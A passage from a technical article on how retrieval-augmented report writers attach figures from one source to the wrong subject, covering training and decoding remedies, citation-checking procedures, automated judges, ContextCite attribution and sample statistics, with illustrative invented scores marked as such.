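Removing the citation markers prevents the writer from copying an old citation, but it leaves the figure in place. It could make a misplaced figure harder to catch. If the markers stayed, the writer might copy the 31% with its citation to Source 2, and the final filter would delete that citation and log the deletion. Without the marker, the writer might cite Source 1 for the figure, and the filter would accept that citation.

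Alternatively, the system could share only what the next writer needs for continuity. The last paragraph may be enough for a smooth transition, and a list of topics already covered may be enough to prevent repetition. The system could also replace figures in the shared text with a neutral word such as "value". The writer would then see that the trial B section reports a fall in relapse, but not the 31% figure. If the new section needs that figure, the outline can supply E7, which contains the number, the trial's name, the quotation and the source.

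## Training and decoding methods that reduce the influence of irrelevant text

A section that compares trials A and B needs both results in the context window, so scoping and filtering can't remove trial B's 31% while the model writes about trial A. Besides masking intrusion heads, a developer who runs an open model can train it to ignore evidence that doesn't apply, or change how it uses its scores to choose the next token. Many of these methods were designed for a different problem, in which a model relies on its memory more than its sources, and some can make bleeding worse.

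### Training on useful and irrelevant passages

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on examples that each contained a question, a passage and the right answer. The passage was equally likely to be the top search result, a low-ranked result, or the top result for a different question. The right answer stayed the same whichever passage was used, so the training favoured using helpful passages and ignoring the others. For simple questions, 1,000 examples were enough, and each model trained in at most 3.5 hours on one graphics processor. For questions that needed several steps, GPT-3 wrote the intermediate questions and answers, and the researchers added a passage for each step.

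The table shows average scores on three sets of questions.

| Passages used in training | Tested with top result | Tested with low-ranked result | Tested with random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| Top results only | 60.7 | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| Mixture | 60.9 | 50.5 | 48.4 |

A model trained and tested without any passages averaged 48.7, so random passages did almost no harm after training on the mixture. But compared with training on top results only, the mixture added 3.2 points when the passages were random and 0.4 when they were low-ranked results. Low-ranked results are more like the page on trial B, because they tend to share the question's topic. Models also seem to copy from them more often. When Yoran and colleagues examined errors by a version without this training, the wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time for low-ranked results and 37% for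 random ones.

The simple questions also came with only one passage each, and a model that ignored it could answer from memory. A report writer usually can't recall trial A's result, so it has to choose between two passages. The training data in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) is closer to this task. Each example contains one to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data, each with its own identifier, and a separate block specifies which instruction and data to use. The right output never changes, so the training penalises a model that chooses by position or wording. A similar example for report writing would tell the model to use record E3 while E7 was also in the context window.

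### Rewarding the use of the right evidence

*Lost in the Noise* tested training with distractors on a wider range of tasks, including maths and tool use. Each training example contains a question, either alone or with a distractor, a hint or both. Some distractors are random documents or chats, and others are passages that a model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning on these examples with reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for doing a task well. One version rewarded only correct final answers. Another added a "rationale-aware" reward when the model copied or paraphrased the helpful information in a marked part of its reasoning. A second model judged whether the first had picked out the right information. The table gives Qwen3 4B's average scores across 11 tests.

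| Method | With random documents | With text resembling the question |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 35.7 | 24.6 |
| Different prompt | 34.8 | 25.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 21.2 | 16.7 |
| Reward for the answer | 38.1 | 31.5 |
| Reward for the answer and the evidence | 44.6 | 33.4 |

The paper prints 55.5 instead of 44.6, but the 11 scores in that row average 44.6 by the paper's own method, the harmonic mean.

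Rewarding the evidence makes sense because a model can reach the right answer from memory or by luck. But with text resembling the question, most of the improvement came from rewarding the answer. On the three tests of answering from documents, the full method scored only 3.0 to 3.6 points higher than the unchanged model. The larger Qwen3 30B also improved less, from 41.6 to 44.4 on average.

Fine-tuning lowered scores in *Lost in the Noise*, but it helped in Yoran and colleagues' experiments. *Lost in the Noise* attributes the decline to the model losing abilities it already had. Yoran and colleagues mostly tested their model on the kinds of questions it had trained on, which would hide such losses. A developer who fine-tunes a report-writing model therefore needs to retest its other skills.

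### Context-aware decoding

Decoding is the step that turns a model's scores into text. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced context-aware decoding, which calculates the logits for the next token twice, once with the sources and once without them:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with sources − α × score without sources

This is the score with sources plus α times the change the sources caused. If α is 0, the score with sources is unchanged. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for tasks in which the context contradicted the model's memory.

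Suppose the model's training data included an early report of trial A that gave a 19% fall in relapse, and the model is now completing "in trial A, relapse fell". The scores in the table are invented, each figure counts as one token, and α is 1.

| Figure | No sources | Source 1 | Source 1, adjusted | Both sources | Both, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (correct) | 2.0 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
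| 19% (from memory) | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 31% (trial B) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 7.5 |

With Source 1 alone, the method works as intended, moving 12% ahead of the remembered 19%, which narrowly led before the adjustment. With both sources, the model would have chosen 12% without the adjustment, but chooses 31% with it. The sources raised 31% by 3.5 and 12% by only 2.5, because the model already gave 12% some support from memory. The formula favours whatever the context boosted most, even if the boost came from the wrong source.

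If the model had learned nothing about either trial in training, both figures might start with the same score. The adjustment would then double the gap between them without changing which one led, so if the wrong figure, 31%, was already ahead, the model would become more likely to output it.

The method assumes that the context is trustworthy, as *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) points out. It can help a great deal when that is true. On questions whose passages had been edited to give a different answer, LLaMA 30B followed the passage 37.7% of the time with the method, up from 9.6% without it.

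In *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested context-aware decoding with Llama 3 8B on trivia questions. It cut accuracy from 36.0% to 27.3% when the passage lacked the answer. It also cut accuracy from 86.9% to 72.5% when the passage contained the answer, so irrelevant text can't be the only cause of the lower accuracy.

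*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a newer comparison of six models, also found losses. Context-aware decoding raised scores by 7.8 points on average when passages contradicted the models' memory but lowered them by 2.1 on ordinary passages. On HotpotQA, where up to eight distracting paragraphs surrounded the useful ones, the score fell from 63.5 to 60.8. Neither study counted how many wrong answers came from a distractor, so the switch to 31% in the table was calculated from the formula, not measured.

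### Adjusting the method when the context is unhelpful

Kim and colleagues reduce α when a passage makes the model less certain. Their method starts from the score without the passage and adds α times the change that the passage caused, where

α = *H*₀ / (*H*₀ + *H*₁)

*H*₀ and *H*₁ measure the model's uncertainty without and with the passage. If a passage raises uncertainty from 0.5 to 2, α is 0.2, and the model relies mostly on memory. In the test with Llama 3, the method raised accuracy to 43.8% when the passage lacked the answer and to 89.2% when the passage contained it.

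The method may not help with two similar trials. A page that clearly gives 31% could make the model more certain and so increase α. Falling back on memory also won't help if the model has never come across the trial.

Lee and colleagues propose Accept-or-Repair, which keeps the model's ordinary answer if it appears in the passage and otherwise generates up to two replacements with contrastive methods. Average scores rose by 12.5 points when passages contradicted the model's memory and by 2.3 points on ordinary passages. But like a search for the number alone, this check would accept 31% for trial A because the figure appears in Source 2.

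*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) found that most context-aware decoding largely amounts to choosing between the model's output with the context and its output without it. Neither option distinguishes one source in the context from another.

### Contrasting one source with another

In *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*, Zhao, Monti and colleagues (2024) compared a relevant passage with an irrelevant one:

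adjusted score = score without passages + α × (score with relevant passage − score with irrelevant passage)

If Source 1 is the relevant passage and Source 2 the irrelevant one, the method lowers the score given to the figure "31%", which only Source 2 supports. On questions from Google searches, a version with a fixed α raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy from 56.1% to 58.9%, while context-aware decoding lowered it to 47.5%. However, the method requires the system to identify the irrelevant passage, and a system that can do that could leave the passage out instead.

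A later method makes this choice automatically and keeps all the documents in the window. In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) describe how it works:

1. The model estimates the probability that each document contains enough information to answer the question.
2. Before each token, the program measures how strongly each document points to one next token.
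3. It adds these two values, both between 0 and 1, to give each document a confidence score.
4. It takes the logits calculated with all the documents and adds ε × (logits with the highest-scoring document − logits with the lowest-scoring one), where ε is the difference between the two documents' confidence scores.

Suppose that, with both sources in the context window, 31% scores 4.5 and 12% scores 4.0. With Source 1 alone, 12% scores 3.6 and 31% scores 0.5. With Source 2 alone, they score 2.0 and 4.0. If the sources' confidence scores are 1.7 and 1.0, ε is 0.7. The adjusted score for 12% is 4.0 + 0.7 × 1.6, or about 5.1, and for 31% it is 4.5 − 0.7 × 3.5, or about 2.1, so the correct figure, 12%, now scores higher. If the model had wrongly given Source 2 the higher confidence score, the same formula would have widened the lead of 31%.

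The researchers tested this on questions about invented company facts, adapted from a set of deep research tasks. One document gave the current answer, and the others gave a wrong answer, an outdated one or none. Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy rose from 17.8% to 21.5% with five documents and from 10.6% to 13.0% with ten, so the model still got most answers wrong. Context-aware decoding didn't help in either case. Most of the distracting documents were about the same fact as the question, rather than a similar subject, so the test only partly resembles confusion between trials.

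The method depends on the model recognising which documents answer the question. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) asked models to distinguish sufficient, insufficient and conflicting evidence. With written instructions, Qwen3.5 9B was correct about a third of the time, no better than chance. A simple classifier that read the activations in one of its layers was 91% accurate. The activations seem to contain information about the evidence that the model's written answers don't reveal, so such a classifier might choose documents more reliably.

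### Encoding documents separately

When a model reads a prompt, it stores vectors for every token and uses them as it writes. Normally, the vectors for one source can include information from earlier sources, so a phrase such as "the trial" could pick up details of a different trial described in an earlier source. Separate encoding prevents this by processing each document alone.

In the simplest design, the model still attends to all the stored vectors together as it writes, so it has access to both 12% and 31% and can still use the wrong one. Separate encoding might also make binding harder, though this is a prediction from Feng and Steinhardt's account and not a measured effect. In their account, a binding label depends on a pair's place in the order, so the first pair in each separately encoded source could get the same label.

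Separate encoding can also reduce accuracy. In *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Corallo and Papotti (2026) gave a Mistral model 90 documents per question. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test | One prompt | Encoded separately, read together | Separate predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64 | 27 | 65–66 |
| MuSiQue | 28 | 11 | 34–36 |
| Natural Questions | 76 | 38 | 80–81 |

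Losing the connections between documents doesn't explain the whole decline in accuracy. That loss would predictably reduce accuracy on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require facts from several documents, but accuracy also halved on Natural Questions, where one document usually contains the answer.

The last column is Corallo and Papotti's own method, in which the model reads each document separately and scores the possible next tokens. The program contrasts these scores with the ones the model gives without any document, adjusts them for the document's relevance in the search, and picks the highest-scoring token across all documents. It then adds that token to the text that every copy of the model continues from.

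This lets the model combine facts by taking one word from one document and the next from another, but it could also produce a merged claim, with "400 patients" from Source 1 and "31%" from Source 2. The search scores are meant to limit the influence of irrelevant documents, and removing them cut a Llama model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 85% to 52%. But pages on trials A and B would probably have similar search scores, so the scores would do little to stop the model from mixing them.

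In one test, storing the vectors in advance cut the wait for the first token from 25.5 seconds to 0.14 seconds. However, the vectors for 1,222 short passages took up about 11 gigabytes with Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers recommend the method for collections that rarely change, so it is poorly suited to a system that runs a new web search for each report.

### Access to the model and tests on long reports

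Developers who receive only text from a commercial model cannot use most of these methods. Even the methods that leave the model's weights unchanged require access to either its scores for every possible next token or its internal vectors.

| Method | Access needed | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training on mixed passages | Weights, to change them | Short answers |
| Rationale-aware reward | Weights, to change them | Short answers, maths and tool use |
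| Context-aware decoding and its adaptive version | All next-token scores | Short answers; summaries of news articles for the original |
| Contrasting sources | All next-token scores, calculated for separate documents | Short answers |
| Separate encoding with separate predictions | Stored vectors and all next-token scores | Short answers, with some summarisation and code |

None of these tests used long reports with citations, but *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) included context-aware decoding as a baseline for longer text and notes that it takes twice the computation of ordinary decoding. Methods that contrast sources can take far more computation, because they need a separate calculation for every document at every token.

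Researchers have trained models on long reports, but with broader goals. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) explains that such reports rarely have a single reliable test of quality. The training in *O-Researcher* (2026) rewards qualities such as comprehensiveness, insight and readability, along with tool use and correct formatting. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) includes a reward for citation precision, which compares the model's citations with a reference set and gives no credit if any are invented. A sentence that gives trial A's result as 31% and cites Source 1 could still receive full credit for its citation.

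A more direct reward would use the subject and value fields in the evidence store. The model would write a section with records for both trials in its context, and a program would reward each figure only if it matched the record for the trial named in the sentence. This would penalise a figure swapped between the trials even when both numbers and both citations were real.

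## Checking a draft for leaked claims and wrong citations

If the evidence store has a field for every figure, a program can compare the draft with the records directly. Most claims in a report don't fit into such fields, so a person or a second model has to read each claim beside its source. That comparison finds unsupported claims but doesn't show what went wrong with them, so the checker also needs to search the rest of the store. The full procedure has five steps:

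1. Split the draft into claims, each with its subject and its citations.
2. Set aside the claims that need no citation.
3. Compare each remaining claim with its cited source alone.
4. If the claim fails, search the evidence store for another record that supports all of it.
5. If no record does, search for the figure or other detail by itself.

A match in step 4 suggests the claim is true but has the wrong citation. A match only in step 5 suggests the model attached a real fact to the wrong subject, although common numbers can match by coincidence. If neither search finds anything, the model probably invented the claim or recalled it from training. The table shows the steps applied to the two trials. Record E3 describes trial A, and E7 describes trial B.

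| Sentence and citation | Does the cited source support it? | Does another record support all of it? | Where the detail appears | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In trial B, relapse fell 31% (Source 1) | No | Yes, E7 | E7 | Wrong citation |
| In trial A, relapse fell 31% (Source 1) | No | No | E7, for trial B | Foreign fact |
| A trial of 400 patients found a 31% fall (Sources 1 and 2) | Each supports half | No | 400 in E3, 31% in E7 | Merged claim |
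| In trial A, relapse fell 19% (Source 1) | No | No | Nowhere | Invention or memory |

Wrong citations may be the most common of these errors. *CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) reports an audit of answers from a question-answering system that the three were building at Amazon. Depending on the model, 67% to 91% of the facts that the cited documents did not support appeared in another document the system had retrieved. If an answer had given one subject's figure for a different subject, the auditors would probably have counted it as a hallucination, because no document gives that figure for that subject.

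Step 2 removes headings, transitions and conclusions that follow from cited claims nearby. For example, "The smaller trial had the larger effect" needs no source of its own, but the checker still has to confirm that it follows from the sentences about the two trials.

In step 3, the judge should see only the cited source. If it also sees Source 2, it may accept "in trial B, relapse fell 31%" and miss that the sentence wrongly cites Source 1. The checking prompt in *CompareDR* (2026) asks for separate verdicts on the citation and the fact, and tells the judge not to accept a citation because a different source supports the claim. It also includes a verdict for insufficient material, so a page that failed to load doesn't count as a contradiction.

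### Splitting sentences without losing the connection

Splitting a sentence and checking each part separately can expose a false claim that the true parts would otherwise hide. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that a gene variant increases two processes in neurons and causes some neurons to degenerate. The variant does increase both processes, but it delays degeneration. A checker accepted the whole sentence, then rejected the claim about degeneration when given that claim alone.

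When a sentence is split into separate claims, each claim must keep its subject. "It cut relapse by 31%" can't be checked until "it" is replaced with "trial B". *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) introduces a method for extracting claims that also identifies sentences whose meaning remains ambiguous in context. Of the claims the method extracted, 99% followed from the original text.

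Checking a draft one fact at a time can miss a merged claim, even if the facts are split carefully. "A trial enrolled 400 patients" and "a trial found a 31% fall" are both true, so both pass, though they may describe different trials. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found the same problem in biographies. A Llama model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with an American football figure's death year. A standard method that checks each fact separately gave the biography a score of 100%.

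Chiang and Lee instead group the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, find the person who fits them best, and check the whole group against that person's page. Under this method, the score of a biography that combined three men named John Hemming fell from 100% to 71%. The 400 patients and the 31% likewise belong to one group because the sentence presents them as coming from one trial. Neither trial's record supports both figures, so the merged claim fails the check.

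A judge can still overlook how the facts in a claim connect. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models false claims about clinical trial reports. Some claims had an obvious error, such as a changed number. In others, the most prominent part was right but several facts were combined incorrectly. GPT-5.4 rejected 94% of the first kind and 89% of the second, while Gemini 3 Flash rejected 87% and 74%. All eight models did worse on the second kind, although with about 200 claims of each kind, the smallest drops could be due to chance.

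Explaining how the relevant facts were related consistently helped, while listing them separately didn't always help. A judge may therefore do better with a record that puts a trial's name, size and result together. Telling Gemini to be stricter made it reject more true claims as well as more false ones.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the evidence for splitting as mixed, because splitting can introduce errors of its own. Splitting can also lose what a passage implies. If a draft gives trial A's final 12% first and its interim 15% second, each figure is right but the result seems to have improved. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) tested checkers on misleading accounts made of true statements in the wrong order. Existing checkers scored below 65% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, so someone also needs to read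 each paragraph as a whole.

### How reliable are automated judges?

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (July 2026), Leung, Lumer and colleagues tested eight models as citation judges. They started with a report on 25 topics and planted errors in about 60% of its cited claims. The 19 kinds of error included facts from another topic and citations to real pages on the wrong topic. This gave 624 pairs of claims and citations. Six models proposed the verdicts to be treated as correct, and a human reviewer checked them all.

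The judges caught most planted errors, from about 86% of the subtlest kinds to nearly 100% of reversed statements. Their main fault was rejecting good citations, with each judge rejecting between 18% and 47% of the citations that supported their claims. Price was a poor guide to accuracy, and on factual support the differences in the judges' overall scores were within the margin of error.

Suppose a draft has 200 citations, of which 20 are bad. A judge that flags 90% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones will flag 18 bad citations and 54 good ones. Three-quarters of the flagged citations would be fine, so deleting every flagged claim would do more harm than good.

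These detection rates may be too high for sources on similar topics. The topics included penguins, sourdough and watch collecting, and a fact about penguins is much easier to spot in a passage on sourdough than trial B's result is in a section on trial A. On cases where the six labelling models had disagreed, all eight judges were worse at deciding whether a source was relevant, although three were better at judging factual support.

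Small entailment models, which estimate whether one text follows from another, can miss even a changed number. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced values, mostly dates, in the passages supplied to a model and asked the same question again. In 35 answers, Qwen2.5 7B repeated the original value from memory and cited passages that did not contain it. An entailment model gave these claims a higher average support score than claims based on the passages (0.33 versus 0.21).

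Abbas and colleagues blame the writing model for choosing citations that agree with its answer, but in this test the cited passages contradicted the answers. A checker that compared the numbers should have caught the mismatches.

In tests on scanned documents, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *AtomCite* that judges with both the page image and its extracted text were about 93% accurate, compared with at most 90.5% for judges with the text alone. Text extraction can lose a table's layout, and with it the link between a number and its row.

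High agreement with human labels can also mislead. A judge in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) agreed with the author's labels on 96% of 50 citations. But 88% of those citations were real, so a judge that always answered "real" would have scored 88%. On 73 citations the author had labelled as fabricated, the judge caught only 78%. A developer can avoid this problem by planting many errors of each kind in correct sections, using sources as similar as trials A and B, and measuring both missed errors and false alarms.

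### When the same fact appears in several places

Some tests treat a citation as correct only if it points to the expected source. That rule fails when several sources, or several pages of one source, contain the same fact. Yuan, Yao and colleagues measured how often this happens in two sets of questions about long documents (*One Fact, Many Places*, October 2026). The answer to one question was that 92% of voters had seen more mudslinging than in past elections. The figure appeared in four places on two pages, but the answer key listed only one of them.

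In the first set, 19.5% of questions had an exact copy of a necessary fact outside the listed location. The true share may be closer to a third, because two human reviewers rechecked some of the questions and found copies that a Claude model had missed in the original labelling. In the second set, 11.4% of the citations scored as wrong pointed to exact copies. When the researchers gave credit for copies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th out of 91 systems and one small model rose from 20th to 4th, because the original scoring had favoured systems that cited every copy.

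Qian and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they collected 2,468 citations to pages outside the known evidence pages. Human annotators found that at least 450 of these citations supported the claims they were cited for.

A judge should therefore decide whether a citation is valid from the content of the cited page. If a review article correctly repeats trial B's 31%, citing the article is valid, though Source 2 is better because it is the original. Citing both doesn't provide two independent pieces of evidence.

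### Did the context cause the error?

Finding trial B's 31% in the evidence store shows that the wrong figure could have come from there, but not that it did. To test this, a developer can have the model redraft the passage many times with and without Source 2, keeping the instructions, earlier text and settings the same. The settings must allow some randomness, or repeated drafts will be identical.

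The counts in this example are invented. In the third version, the developer changes 31% to 37% everywhere in Source 2.

| Evidence in the window | Drafts | Trial A given 31% | Trial A given 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| Source 1 and unrelated text as long as Source 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Both sources, with 31% changed to 37% | 20 | 0 | 6 |

If Source 2 made no difference, the chance that all seven errors in the first two rows would fall in the first row is about 0.4%. The unrelated text keeps the prompt the same length, so a change in length can't explain the result. The third row is stronger evidence, because the 37% appears only in the altered source. If the 31% had appeared about as often without Source 2, the likely causes would be the model's memory or another part of the prompt.

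Abbas and colleagues changed values to distinguish memory from context, and their results suggest two precautions. The change should cover titles as well as text, because leaving the old value in titles roughly doubled the share of answers that seemed to come from memory. The new value should also be believable. Qwen2.5 7B still answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years.

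Removing a source may have no visible effect if copies of its content remain elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues covered the listed location of a fact and asked four models the question again. For 41% to 56% of the questions a model had first answered correctly, it still answered correctly with only that location covered, but answered wrongly once the researchers covered every known copy. So testing Source 2 also means removing its result from shared notes and finished sections.

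Detecting rare errors takes more drafts. If the model makes a mistake in 5% of drafts, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in any of 20 drafts, but only about a 5% chance that it won't appear in any of 60. Repeating the test for every claim would take a lot of drafts, so it is most useful for serious errors or a source that seems to cause several errors.

### Measuring influence with ContextCite

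Removing one suspect at a time is slow when there are many. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a method that estimates the influence of every part of the context together. It divides the context into parts, usually sentences, and removes a random selection of them, each with a probability of one half. It then calculates the probability *p* that the model would still write the original statement. After repeating this, usually 32 times, it fits the equation

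log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

Here *v*₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 if it is missing, and *w*₁ is that sentence's influence score. A score of 3 means including the sentence multiplies the odds of the statement by about 20. The fitting procedure sets most scores to zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This is also why 32 rounds were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

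If a sentence about trial B scores highly for a claim about trial A, that is good evidence of bleeding. But high scores don't show whether the model combined its sources correctly. In one example, Llama 3 70B wrote that Steven Wilson had worked with the band King Crimson and had released a solo album in 2011. The two highest-scoring passages were one about the album and one about his collaborations. The model was right to combine them because both describe Wilson. A claim that wrongly combines trials A and B could produce the same pattern of scores.

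A low score is harder to interpret, for several reasons:

- **Copies share the credit.** When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on facts with copies, the listed passage received about a third of the score it would otherwise have had.
- **The model may already know the fact.** Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, found that training a model on the supplied material changed which passages ContextCite ranked highest. In Abbas and colleagues' tests, its scores distinguished memory from context no better than chance.
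- **The figure may come from the draft.** ContextCite keeps the response written so far. If the section on trial B has already given the 31%, removing Source 2 may have little effect on the next section.

Removing sentences can also create the error under investigation. Without the sentence that names trial B, "relapse fell 31%" may seem to describe trial A. Removing whole records instead avoids this if each record names its subject.

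Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that running 32 rounds of ContextCite takes 32 times as much computation as generating the original response, though testing more statements from the same response adds little. *Tokengeist* (2026) describes a set-up that needed 64 passes through the model, compared with one for attention-based methods. Like context-aware decoding, ContextCite also needs the model's token probabilities.

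### What a sample can establish

Few developers can have people check every claim, so they usually check a random sample. If 12 of 100 sampled claims are unsupported, the best estimate is 12%, but the true rate could easily be higher or lower. The Wilson interval, which both Yuan and colleagues and Abbas and colleagues use, gives a plausible range:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

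Here *p* is the share found, *n* is the number of claims checked, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Unsupported claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 12 of 100 | 7.0% to 19.8% |
| 6 of 100 | 2.8% to 12.5% |
| 60 of 500 | 9.4% to 15.1% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 3.7% |

A fall from 12 errors to 6 after a change to the system could therefore be due to chance. The share of each type of error is even less certain. If 8 of the 12 unsupported claims were misattributions, the interval for their share would run from about 39% to 86%. A developer who wants to know whether a change reduced bleeding needs a much larger sample, or a set of test sections chosen because they contain similar sources.

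The formula also assumes that the verdicts are right and the claims are independent. A hundred claims from one report may depend on the same bad note, and they are weak evidence about the system's other reports. Checking ten claims from each of ten reports is a better test of the system.

### Choosing a repair

The repair depends on which search found a match. For a wrong citation, the checker replaces Source 1 with Source 2 and leaves the sentence unchanged. For a foreign fact, the checker replaces trial A's 31% with the 12% in E3. Changing the citation instead would leave the sentence false and make the error harder to notice, because the cited page would contain the number.

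Automatic citation repair can make that mistake. Maheshwari and colleagues' simplest method counts the words that a claim shares with each retrieved document and cites the closest match. "In trial A, relapse fell 31%" shares the trial's name with Source 1 and the figure with Source 2, so the method could cite either. It always cites a document, even when none supports the claim, so the new citation also needs to be checked.

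The merged claim needs two sentences, one for each trial, with separate citations. If a section contains several such errors, or redrafting has shown that one source causes them, it is safer to rewrite the section from narrower evidence. The new draft can contain new errors, so it has to go through the same procedure. If the false claim came from a note, the developer should correct the note first. Testing each agent against its own inputs can show which agent wrote the false claim.

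A claim with no match anywhere needs another search and should be deleted if that finds nothing. Deleting every claim that fails the check without looking elsewhere would discard many true ones. In Qian and colleagues' test of 928 citations, 34% were correct and another 39% were attached to true claims but pointed to the wrong page. Their system moves a citation if a nearby page supports the claim, removes the claim if none does, and keeps but flags the claim if its text and image checks conflict. This raised the share of correct citations to 87–90% and kept about 92% of the correct claims. The system searched only within two pages of the cited one, but the right source for a claim in a report may be anywhere in the evidence store.

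Correcting a figure can also make another sentence false. If trial A's reported fall is corrected from 31% to 12%, the draft's conclusion that the two trials agreed has to change too.
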